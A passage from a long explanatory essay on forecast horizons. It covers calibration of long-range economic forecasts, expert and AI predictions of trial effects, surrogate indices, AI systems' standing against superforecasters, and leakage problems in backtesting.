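At 50 years no model was well calibrated for either group. Even at 25 years the random walk's results varied widely between series, and Lunsford and West judged it acceptable partly on a different measure, which pools the forecasts for all the series. According to their online appendix (2024), the random walk's ranges for long-term interest rates contained the true average only 46% of the time at 10 years and 24% at 25 years.

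Several features of the study limit what it can show about foresight. The models forecast the average over the whole period, which is much easier than forecasting the value in its final year. If annual growth varies by 2 points around its average, independently from year to year, average growth over 25 years varies by only 0.4 points. The periods also overlap. Each series contains at most about ten separate 10-year periods, four 25-year periods and two 50-year periods, so there is little evidence even for the failure at 50 years. And researchers made the forecasts afterward by running models on old data, so the results don't show that people at the time would have picked the right model or trusted its range.

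### Calibrated but nearly uninformative

Forecasts can be uninformative after two years and well calibrated after 25 because ranges can be calibrated without any resolution. The same is true of the forecasts of someone who always states the base rate. The ranges only have to be wide enough and in the right place on average, so they could be the same every year.

Two of Lunsford and West's models give exactly the same central forecast, the past average, so those forecasts are equally accurate. One model is much better calibrated, however, because it allows for long runs of good or bad years, which makes its ranges about 39% wider. Its 68% ranges contained the true ten-year average 64% of the time in the median series for growth, inflation and similar variables. The other model assumes that each year is independent of the last, and its 68% ranges contained the true average only 50% of the time.

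For the same group of variables, the model that assumes a return to average had the same typical error as the past average at 10 years and a 1% larger error at 25. For interest rates and similar variables, the random walk, which uses today's value as the forecast, had a typical error 31% smaller than that of the past average at 10 years but 11% larger at 25.

Forecasts that contain information have to vary. For the harbour's vacancy rate, the variance of the outcomes equalled the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the errors, and the same is true whenever forecasters use what they know as well as possible. Isiklar and Lahiri use this to explain why private forecasts for different years start close together and spread out as the target year approaches. When forecasters know almost nothing specific about a year, their best forecast is close to the average. A forecaster who gives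 bold and varied five-year growth forecasts is therefore probably adding noise, unless they have information that most forecasters lack.

A wide forecast range can still be useful if it reflects the real uncertainty. A city that knows how much its tax income might vary over 25 years can decide how large a reserve to keep or how much debt is safe. The US Social Security Administration uses low-cost and high-cost scenarios in this way, although its projections run to 75 years, which is longer than any horizon at which Lunsford and West found a well-calibrated model.

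### Growth rates, levels and trends

The short content horizons apply to growth rates, not to the size of an economy. Someone who knows only that a country usually grows by 2% a year can still predict that its GDP will be about 10% larger in five years. Breitung and Knüppel cite Diebold and Kilian (2001), who found longer horizons for GDP's deviation from its trend than studies have found for growth rates. Lunsford and West describe a study by Granger and Jeon (2007) in which the level of GDP 10 and 15 years ahead almost always fell within the 90% range of a very simple model.

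However, small errors in a growth rate compound over time. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of Lunsford and West's study, gives a long-run forecast of 1.5% a year for labour productivity growth, with a range from 1% to 2%. Over 25 years, productivity would rise by 28% at the bottom of that range and by 64% at the top.

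The IMF's overestimates of growth add up in the same way. If growth is on target next year, 0.3 points below the forecast the year after, and 0.5 points below it in each of the following three years, GDP after five years will be about 1.8% smaller than the IMF expected. A city that based its budget on the forecast would be short of money from the second year onwards, by a larger amount each year.

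A five-year target for a harbour district is usually a level, such as the number of people who work there. An official may be able to forecast that level fairly well from the district's trend, even with no idea whether the fifth year will be a boom or a slump. But if two plans would benefit equally from the trend, an accurate forecast of it doesn't show which plan is better.

### What the record cannot show about a policy

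Nearly all these forecasts are state forecasts, so their errors are weak evidence of how well the same forecasters understand the effect of a tax cut or a higher interest rate.

Successful policy can even hide such understanding. Suppose a central bank knew exactly how interest rates affect inflation and used them to cancel every change it could foresee. Inflation would then miss the bank's target only because of shocks that nobody foresaw, so no forecast could beat simply predicting that inflation will be on target. Inflation's content horizon would be zero, even though the bank's causal forecasts were perfect. Real central banks are far from this extreme, but they do try to steer inflation, so they may cause part of its unpredictability.

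Some official projections are closer to causal forecasts because they depend on an assumed policy. Breitung and Knüppel note that the three-year projections by staff of the euro area's central banks assume a particular path for interest rates. They say readers should treat these projections more as scenarios than as forecasts at longer horizons. If interest rates take another path, a missed projection may not show whether the staff understood the economy. If rates do follow the assumed path, the outcome tests the projection for that path but doesn't show what a different policy would have done.

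The IMF's record includes forecasts for countries that had agreed to carry out certain policies in return for IMF loans. Its growth forecasts for these countries were slightly more optimistic one and two years ahead than those for emerging and low-income economies in general, but the bias was about the same at four and five years. The extra optimism could mean that the IMF overrated the effects of the policies, that governments did not fully carry them out, or that the countries were in deeper trouble than the IMF realised. Forecast errors can't separate these explanations, because they measure how far growth differed from what the IMF expected, not from what it would have been without the policies.

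## Predicting what an action will cause

A randomised trial can estimate what would have happened without a policy, which economic records don't show. Suppose 1,000 small firms apply for the city's grants and a lottery picks 500 winners. The two groups differ only by chance, so the losers' results show roughly what would have happened to the winners without the money. If the winners employ 6.4 people on average a year later and the losers employ 6.0, the estimated effect of a grant is 0.4 jobs per firm. Researchers can then use that estimate to score predictions made in advance.

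### Scoring a forecast against a trial

To compare trials with different outcomes, researchers usually divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much it varies between people or firms. If the SD of employment is 4 jobs, an effect of 0.4 jobs is 0.1 SD.

The trial's result is itself only an estimate, because the lottery might have favoured firms that were going to grow anyway. Its standard error, the typical size of such chance errors, would be about 0.25 jobs here. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.7 jobs both miss the estimate by 0.3, and the trial can't show which is closer to the truth. If f is the forecast, τ (tau) is the true effect and SE is the standard error, the expected squared error is

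(f − τ)² + SE²

Even a prediction that matched the true effect exactly would usually differ from the measured effect, because the measurement includes sampling error. Researchers who know the standard error (SE) can correct for this by subtracting SE² from the prediction's squared error.

Scoring a ten-year forecast normally takes ten years. Bernard explained on Manifund that he avoided most of the wait by choosing seven trials that were already under way. Their results from years five to ten were due soon, but forecasters could see only the short-run results, typically from about two years after the start. Predicting the effect in year ten was therefore close to making an eight-year forecast, though slightly easier, because the forecasters already knew about any recession or pandemic in the intervening years.

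### Picking the better policy

People do fairly well at predicting effects that appear almost at once. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), DellaVigna and Pope compared 18 ways of motivating nearly 10,000 people to work hard at a simple online task. For example, some people were paid more, and some were told how others had done. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academic experts the results for three of the methods and asked them to predict the other 15. The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

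An official choosing between plans needs to rank them correctly more than to predict the exact effect of each. Individual experts' rankings of the treatments correlated at about 0.4 with the true ranking, and the ranking from their average forecast correlated at 0.83. Students and online workers were worse than the experts at predicting how hard people would work, but they ranked the treatments just as well. Many of their errors raised or lowered all their forecasts together, as when the official overestimated jobs by 500 under every harbour plan and still picked the right one.

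Otis directly tested whether experts can pick the more effective of two policies, using seven large trials in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. The policies included psychotherapy and training in soft skills, and the outcomes included employment, household consumption and COVID-19 vaccination. Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts. Individual experts picked the more effective policy 65% of the time, which implies only a modest correlation between predicted and actual effects. Averaging the forecasts of ten experts raised this rate by 18 percentage points. Averaging 30 raised it to 86%, or to 92% when the trial had found a reasonably clear difference.

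Averaging estimates could make officials much better at choosing between the harbour plans. The tram brings 300 more jobs than the grants. Suppose an official's estimate of that difference has a typical error of 780 jobs. If the errors follow a bell curve, the official picks the tram 65% of the time. Averaging the estimates of ten such officials with independent errors would cut the typical error to about 250 jobs and raise the success rate to 89%. Averaging 30 estimates would raise it to 98%. Otis's crowds improved less than this, as one would expect if experts share some errors or if some policies were nearly tied.

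In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect predictions of their results. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. People overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, though expertise in a project's field did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate, whereas DellaVigna and Pope had found that more confident students and online workers made somewhat better predictions.

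Neither of the two larger collections shows how quickly accuracy falls with time horizon. Otis's 65% combines all the comparisons, so it doesn't describe any one horizon. DellaVigna and Vivalt used results that arrived at most about five years after the forecasts, and their averages don't separate early effects from late ones.

### Optimism that evidence fails to correct

Evaluators can also pick the wrong plan because they ignore evidence that it doesn't work. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* (Ahrenshop et al.) reports a test of this in 280 academics and policy researchers, who forecast the results of a trial in the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. Members of the provincial assembly recorded phone messages for their constituents, some with a question that people could answer by pressing a key. The calls were meant to change people's opinions of their politicians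 and government and make them more likely to judge politicians by results. They had no significant effect in either a 2016 pilot or the full trial.

The forecasters often expected effects more than five times as large as the measured ones. The researchers then told them that the pilot had found no effect. People who claimed no expertise in the subject adjusted their forecasts as expected, but self-described experts were especially unresponsive. The forecasters also underestimated how many people would answer the phone and overestimated how many of those would answer the question, each by about 25 percentage points. All the forecasts were about one round of results after the phone campaign, so we can't tell from them whether optimism grows with the horizon.

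Experience seems to reduce this optimism without removing it. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists overestimate the effects of nudges, small changes in how people are offered a choice. The most experienced scientists overestimated these effects less than novices did, but their own overestimate was still larger than the difference between the two groups.

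People can also expect too much of a programme that works. In *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (2023), Casey, Glennerster and colleagues revisited an aid programme in Sierra Leone that had put local communities in charge of development projects. Eleven years after its launch, they found large and lasting gains in local public goods and market activity, and modest improvements in local institutions. But local policymakers had been too optimistic about what such programmes achieve.

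### Effects after five years or more

Bouguen et al. (2019), in *Using randomized controlled trials to estimate long-run impacts in development economics*, found that researchers had followed up relatively few trials over the long run, though several follow-ups estimated large benefits.

The most direct test of long-run causal forecasting is *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), by Bernard and Schoenegger. They collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people, who predicted short-run and long-run effects in Bernard's seven trials, each of which had measured an effect after at least five years. The participants were academics, lay people recruited online, and forecasters with strong records on forecasting sites.

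Both the academics and the experienced forecasters were more accurate than the lay people. The experienced forecasters beat the academics on Bernard's preferred measure, the logarithmic score, which takes account of the whole range of effects a person considers possible. When he compared only people's central guesses, he found no significant difference between these two groups. All three groups were overconfident, but the experienced forecasters were less so, which explains at least part of their lead. Bernard had hoped to recruit 30 experienced forecasters but fell short, partly because $50 an hour was too little for many.

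Neither the academics nor the experienced forecasters consistently beat simple benchmarks. Averaging people's forecasts improved accuracy, as it had for Otis. But giving randomly chosen participants advice on forecasting, more detail about the policy or information about the local setting did not measurably help, although training had helped in the Good Judgment Project. An official who asks for a longer description of each harbour plan may therefore feel better informed without predicting its effects any better.

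The experienced forecasters were more accurate than the academics and lay people in both the short-run and the long-run forecasts. But this ranking doesn't show how quickly accuracy declined, because all three groups could have become much less accurate with time while keeping the same order.

Comparing raw errors at two horizons can also mislead because effects often fade. If an effect shrinks from 0.2 SD after two years to 0.05 SD after ten, someone who always predicts zero has a squared error of 0.04 at two years and 0.0025 at ten. The later forecast looks better, although it took no more foresight. As with Brier scores, errors at each horizon need to be compared with a baseline for that horizon.

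### Language models as forecasters of trials

Language models have recently beaten simple benchmarks at this task. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave them the plans that researchers had registered for their studies, almost all of them randomised trials, and asked what the effects would be. The results came out after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the web. The newest, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers released since May 2026. The mean squared errors for those papers, in squared SDs, were:

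| Forecast | All questions | Questions with a known standard error, after subtracting SE² |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |

In the last column, Astra's error is 55% lower than the error of the rule that predicts the average effect, even though that rule uses results nobody had when the forecasts were made. The models were also fairly well calibrated. Five of the six models Vivalt tested gave 80% ranges that contained the result 75–83% of the time, and the figure for GPT-5.1, the oldest, was 65%.

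Past trials of the same policy may be a weaker guide than these forecasts. In an older collection of trials in poor countries, Vivalt predicted each paper's results from the other papers on the same policy and outcome. These predictions missed by an average of 0.170 SD, while Astra missed by 0.098 SD on the newer trials. The two sets of trials differ, so the model's skill may not explain the whole gap.

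Vivalt needed studies with detailed plans that closely matched the published results, and these may be the easiest to forecast. Errors tended to be smaller for studies with longer plans, although other differences between the studies could explain this. The models might also have seen some results in training, but each model still beat the average-effect rule when Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those it had predicted best. Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with people answering the same questions. The comparison also combined effects measured at different times after treatment, so it doesn't show how far ahead the models can predict.

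### Estimating late effects from early ones

Evaluators can predict an action's long-run effects better if they have some early results. A doctor who wants to know whether an operation on a tumour prolongs life might measure the operation's effect on the tumour's size, then look up how tumour size relates to survival. Here tumour size is a surrogate outcome, a short-run measurement used to estimate a long-run effect. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed the surrogate index, which combines many short-run outcomes.

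Suppose the city has first-year results from its grant lottery and wants to know how the grants will affect employment after ten years. It also has ten years of old records on similar firms. It uses these records to find a formula that predicts a firm's employment in year ten from its size, sales and debts in year one, then applies the formula to every firm in the lottery. If predicted employment averages 7.2 for the winners and 7.0 for the losers, the estimated ten-year effect is 0.2 jobs per firm.

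In a talk on the method, Bernard said that it rests on demanding assumptions. The whole long-run effect must pass through the short-run measurements. If the winners spent their grants on apprentices who became productive only in year four, the first-year figures would miss most of the benefit. No unmeasured factor, such as good management, must affect both the early and the late outcomes. Early results must also predict late ones the same way in the lottery as in the old records.

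That last assumption is part of a wider problem with predicting future effects from past ones. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (2024) explains that the conditions that determine an effect's size, such as how easily firms can borrow, can change after the data end.

The method also suits a one-off action better than a continuing policy. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran et al., 2024) points out that a continuing treatment keeps affecting people directly, so it can't meet the condition that its whole effect pass through early measurements. A one-off grant might meet that condition, but a tram that runs every day for decades would not.

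Bernard first tested the surrogate index on two trials in Colombia that paid students to stay in school. He treated one trial as the old records and the other as the new experiment, then compared the estimates with the true results 12 years after the start. When the short-run data included whether students had entered higher education by year eight, every estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval. Without that information, the estimates dropped to around zero, far from the true effect. Bernard concluded that the method worked well over four or five years but poorly at about ten. A discussant noted that two of the three payment schemes had little or no long-run effect, so those estimates could have been right only because they were close to zero.

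Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, extended the test to nine long-running trials in development economics. The surrogate index underestimated positive long-run effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because some surrogates were missing. Bernard, Lee and Wang suggest treating the index's estimates as a reasonable lower bound.

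They also found that the surrogate index's standard errors were on average 52% as large as those from the actual long-run outcomes. A trial using the actual outcomes would need about 3.7 times as many participants to match that precision. One likely reason is that the surrogate index leaves out the decade of luck, unrelated to the grants, that affects actual employment in year ten.

An estimate's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its squared standard error. With a bias of 0.05 SD, the surrogate index therefore has a lower error than the real long-run results if

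0.05² + (0.52 × SE)² < SE²

where SE is the standard error of the real results. This holds when SE is above about 0.06 SD. In a small or noisy trial, an estimate from early data could be closer to the truth than the results of waiting ten years.

Bernard and colleagues found no sign that the bias was smaller where the formula predicted long-run outcomes more accurately in the old records. A formula can be good at predicting which firms will be large in ten years and still miss part of what a grant does for them. The bias also matters for choosing between plans, because it may be larger for a plan whose benefits come through effects that nobody measured early on. Using surrogates as a training signal would create the same problem.

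### How the noise grows

The nine-trial study was inconclusive about whether the bias grows with the horizon. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard then studied how the noise grows, using eight trials and horizons of one to 20 years. Most of the trials had surveyed people several times, so he could predict the same result over different horizons. For example, he could estimate the ten-year effect of deworming on income from two years of data (an eight-year horizon) or from six (a four-year horizon). This keeps easy questions from making long-range predictions look more accurate than they are, as may have happened on PredictionBook.

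After removing the average bias and adjusting for question difficulty, Bernard found that the mean squared error grew by about 0.0009 a year. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no growth. Without the difficulty adjustment, the estimate was 0.0026 a year. The growth looked roughly linear, but there was too little data to rule out a curve.

These forecasts had a large advantage over ratings of new plans because they started from at least one round of real results. Researchers may also be more likely to follow up trials that looked promising early on, and the later effects of those trials could be unusually easy to predict.

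### How much of a noisy estimate to believe

An evaluator should not take a noisy estimate at face value. Suppose the true effect of a plan is b and the evaluator has an estimate

s = b + e

where e is noise that averages zero and is unrelated to b. Before seeing the estimate, the evaluator expects an effect of zero, because most plans of this kind achieve little and some do harm. Let V be the variance of the true effects and N the variance of the noise. If the evaluator believes a share k of the estimate, the mean squared error is

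(1 − k)² × V + k² × N

The first part is the cost of believing too little, and the second is the cost of believing noise. The total is lowest when

k = V / (V + N)

This share is also the squared correlation between the estimate and the true effect. Their covariance is V and their variances are V + N and V, so

r² = V² / (V × (V + N)) = V / (V + N)

If similar plans create no jobs on average, the evaluator should therefore multiply the estimate by r². With r = 0.5, an estimate of 400 jobs gives a best guess of 100. If similar plans create m jobs on average, the best guess is m + r² × (s − m), where s is the estimate. With m = 200, that gives 250 jobs.

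Shrinking every estimate by the same share leaves the order of the plans unchanged, but the order can change when some estimates are noisier and have to be shrunk more. If the tram's estimate is 500 jobs with an r² of 0.2 and the grants' estimate is 200 jobs with an r² of 0.8, multiplying each estimate by its r² gives best guesses of 100 jobs for the tram and 160 for the grants.

The rule applies to raw estimates. Applying it to a forecast that already allows for uncertainty shrinks the forecast twice. Vivalt found that when one of the three newest models predicted an effect 0.10 SD larger, the actual result was 0.086 to 0.090 SD larger on average. These models' forecasts already included most of the necessary shrinkage, so they need to be cut by only 10–14%, even if their correlation with the results is low.

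### Five centuries from twenty years of data

Bernard put his measurements into this rule, with a V of 0.054 taken from the trials' true long-run effects and an N that starts at zero and grows in a straight line. The share of an estimate to believe is then:

| Yearly growth in noise | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 (central estimate) | 92% | 86% | 75% |
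| 0.0031 (top of the 95% interval) | 78% | 64% | 47% |

The assumption that the noise starts at zero probably makes the early figures too generous. Across all horizons, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.133, which is a variance of about 0.018. The central line does not reach that level until year 20. For an official who has a written plan but no early results, the right share at five years could be far below 92%.

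Bernard also extended the line far beyond the data. The share falls to 10% when the noise reaches nine times V, which takes 9 × 0.054 / 0.0009 = 540 years. Rethink Priorities gives 561 years in the results table and summary, and the small difference could be due to rounding. That figure matches Bernard's data better than the 1,600 years in the introduction, which would require the noise to grow only about a third as fast as he measured.

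Both numbers are extrapolations, not measured limits on foresight. They assume that the line continues indefinitely, which Bernard calls a "heroic assumption". The share reaches 10% after 158 years if we use the top of the confidence interval instead of the central estimate. The result also depends on V staying the same for centuries. A reader pointed out in a comment that if the true effects of most actions fade, V shrinks too, and the evaluator should believe even less of a long-run estimate.

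Bernard and Vivalt discuss horizons of this length in "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay written in response, they see incomplete data and nonlinear change as major obstacles to forecasting decades or centuries ahead. Bernard's own extrapolation shows how much these obstacles matter. The share could fall to 10% after 68 years if the noise grows at an increasing rate rather than linearly, or after 13,276 years if its growth slows. Twenty years of data from eight trials aren't enough to determine how the noise grows.

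## Whether AI systems can see further than their judges

An official who can't tell which harbour plan will bring more jobs could ask an AI system for a forecast. AI forecasters now do about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. It is much less clear whether they can help people forecast five years ahead. The AI system that writes the plans might also predict effects that the official can't, in which case the official would be rating the plans without knowing some of their likely effects.

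### Level with the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly puts new questions to AI systems. Some questions are about series of figures, such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025 GPT-4.5 was the best model, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In a later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute expected the models to catch up in November 2026.

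AI systems likely matched superforecasters sooner than that. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind was not statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

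ForecastBench also reports accuracy on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. Harford's description of the scale fits the formula

100 × (1 − √Brier score)

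so 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097 and 62.8 to about 0.138.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the ones the AI systems now answer. The institute adjusts for difficulty but warns that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teamwork had improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a financial interest in the comparison.

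Metaculus avoids the problem by giving bots and ten professional forecasters the same questions in the same season. In Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the team of the ten best bots had these scores against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals won:

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
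| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in the last two seasons is small enough to be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026. The Metaculus Cup is open to everyone, and on 20 August, before the contest had ended, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports this standing and credits the bots' capacity for research, since a model can do in half an hour what would take de Neufville a week. De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds one of the competing bots.

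### Copied forecasts and new information

Part of the AI systems' success may come from copying market prices, which a city's harbour plans don't have. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on questions from prediction markets, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, according to Good Judgment. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), compared 527 forecasters with the prices. After allowing for the number of tests, it found that none of them, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, did better than the price.

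However, an AI forecast can help even when it is less accurate than the forecast an official already has. Suppose an official gives each of 100 events a 50% chance, an AI system gives each 75%, and 60 of them happen. The official's Brier score is 0.25 and the AI system's is worse, at 0.2625. But moving the official's forecast 40% of the way towards the AI system's gives 60%, which scores 0.24.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when this is possible. Let g be the existing forecast, f the model's forecast and y the outcome. The combined forecast is

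g + λ(f − g)

where λ (lambda) says how far to move. Let A be the average of (f − g)², and M the average of (f − g)(g − y). The best λ is −M/A, and it lowers the Brier score by M²/A. In the example, A is 0.0625 and M is −0.025, so λ is 0.4 and the gain is 0.01. If the model's disagreement has no connection with the existing forecast's errors, M is zero and the model adds nothing, however accurate it is.

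Tiwari and colleagues tested four fairly weak AI models on 4,974 questions. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models, but combining the two improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%. The models helped most on questions where few people had traded or made forecasts. When the researchers showed a model the existing forecast first, the potential gain from combining them fell by about half. An official should therefore get the AI system's forecast before revealing their own.

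Human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress many times, so combining their forecasts would have helped little on that subject. For example, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, within the year.

### How far ahead the questions look

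These results cover short horizons. A system joins ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submission, so its first ranking depends on questions that resolved within those 50 days. The spring 2026 tournament began on 7 January, and according to Metaculus, all 297 scored questions were about events that resolved by the end of May. Every forecast in the tournament therefore had a horizon of less than five months, which is less than a twelfth of the horizon of a five-year plan.

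Few studies split AI forecasters' accuracy by horizon. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) does so for two models trained on the task and for GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model. Higher scores are better:

| Model | Short horizons | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 8 billion parameters | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Trained model, 30 billion parameters | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 |

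The two columns come from different questions, so scores are comparable only within a column, but the models rank differently in each. Someone choosing a forecaster by its short-range record would have picked the larger trained model, whose long-range forecasts were worse than GLM-5.3's.

Agreement between forecasters can't replace a track record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave a probability of 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three may be right, or they may have started from the same base rates and missed the same thing, and nobody can score their forecasts for 14 years.

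### Forecasts that depend on the choice

An official choosing between plans could ask an AI system a conditional question, such as how many jobs the district will have if the city builds the tram. Even a perfect answer can mislead the official about the tram's effect. Suppose a regional boom and a slump are equally likely, and the district will have 12,000 jobs in a boom and 10,000 in a slump, whatever the city does. The city has more money in a boom, so it builds the tram with probability 80% in a boom and 20% in a slump. A perfect conditional forecast is then 11,600 jobs if the city builds the tram and 10,400 if it doesn't. The tram has no effect on jobs, and the forecasts differ by 1,200 only because the city is more likely to build it in a boom.

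The remedy is to compare outcomes with and without the tram in a boom, do the same for a slump, and average the two differences. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. Alexander reports that at least one company does something similar, but that no study has measured how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a condition that matters.

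When the Forecasting Research Institute tested models around late 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The models Vivalt tested did well at causal forecasts, but they worked from detailed plans for controlled studies.

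### How models learn to forecast

Developers can train a model on questions that have already resolved, as long as the model doesn't know the answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) started with about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions about each article, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. A second model threw out unclear questions and rewrote those that gave away the answer. Of about 745,000 questions, 52,183 remained.

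The model in training answers each question several times, and each time it also states a probability q that its answer is right. Part of the reward is

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if the answer is wrong

If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states probability q, the expected reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability, as with the Brier score. Training then raises the probability of answers whose reward was above the average for their question.

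If the model reports its confidence q honestly, its expected reward is p², so finding an answer with a 10% chance of being right instead of a 5% chance raises that reward by less than 0.01. This helps to explain why, in Chandak and colleagues' experiments, rewarding only this score discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions. Rewarding only correct answers harmed its calibration, so they combined the two rewards. On questions from May to August 2025, their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models.

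This kind of training gives a model tens of thousands of rounds of feedback without any waiting, a large advantage over an official who sees eight five-year plans in a career. But the questions in the final set all resolved within 16 months, between January 2024 and April 2025. To learn five-year forecasting in the same way, a model would have to know nothing about the past five years. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on questions in date order doesn't solve this, because a model that has just learned the outcomes up to last month is still practising only short-range forecasts.

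### When the answer leaks into the test

Researchers also test forecasters on questions that have already resolved, a method called backtesting. They ask a model to forecast as if from a past date and compare its answers with what happened. Backtests would be ideal for measuring accuracy at long horizons, but information from after that date can reach the model in several ways.

When researchers test a model only on questions whose answers they already know, the choice of questions can reveal those answers to the model. If a researcher in 2025 already knows whether Queen Elizabeth lived to 100, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Similarly, the answer to whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can be known in 2024 only if the war has begun. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test, and at least 10% in another,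 had this flaw. It affects long horizons most, because when a question has a distant deadline, only one of its possible answers can be known early.

Search engines also leak later information, even when results are limited to earlier dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages had wrong dates. Others were old, but the search engine ranked them highly because of later events.

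The model itself may know the outcome from its training data. Developers' stated cutoff dates for that data are only approximate. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) found signs of such knowledge when a model predicted election winners from candidates' biographies. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) reports only a modest effect in a test on financial news, but warns that the effect depends on the model and the task.

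### Models that stop at a past date

A model trained only on text from before a certain date can't have learned from later text. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built chat models this way and treat their accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what was predictable at the time. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a similar series with a different cutoff for each year. A model with a 2000 cutoff could make 25-year forecasts that researchers can score today, and a series of cutoffs would produce forecasts of the same event from five, ten and 25 years ahead.

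Some models were trained only on much older text. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained Talkie on text published before 1931. Its answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on books and records from 1700 to 1913.

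Both teams measured how surprising the models found short descriptions of real events. If a model gives a text the probability P, its surprise is

−log₂(P) / length of the text in bytes

Events after the cutoff surprised the models more than events before it. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes Talkie's makers, who write that its surprise rose most for events in the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off. The levelling off looks like a content horizon, but the curve reflects changes in language as well as failures of foresight, because descriptions of later events contain more words missing from pre-1931 texts. Talkie's makers plan better tests of how its forecasts worsen at longer horizons.

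Keeping later information out of these models is hard. Scanned books carry modern library stamps and notes. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie could name the American president of 1936. The models are also weak, because so little old text survives in usable form. TypewriterLM answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. If such a model fails to predict an event 25 years ahead, the event may have been unpredictable, or a better model might have predicted it from the same books.

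### What weather forecasting has that planning lacks

Weather is the clearest case of machines extending the range of useful forecasts. AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The extra day gives people more time to evacuate.

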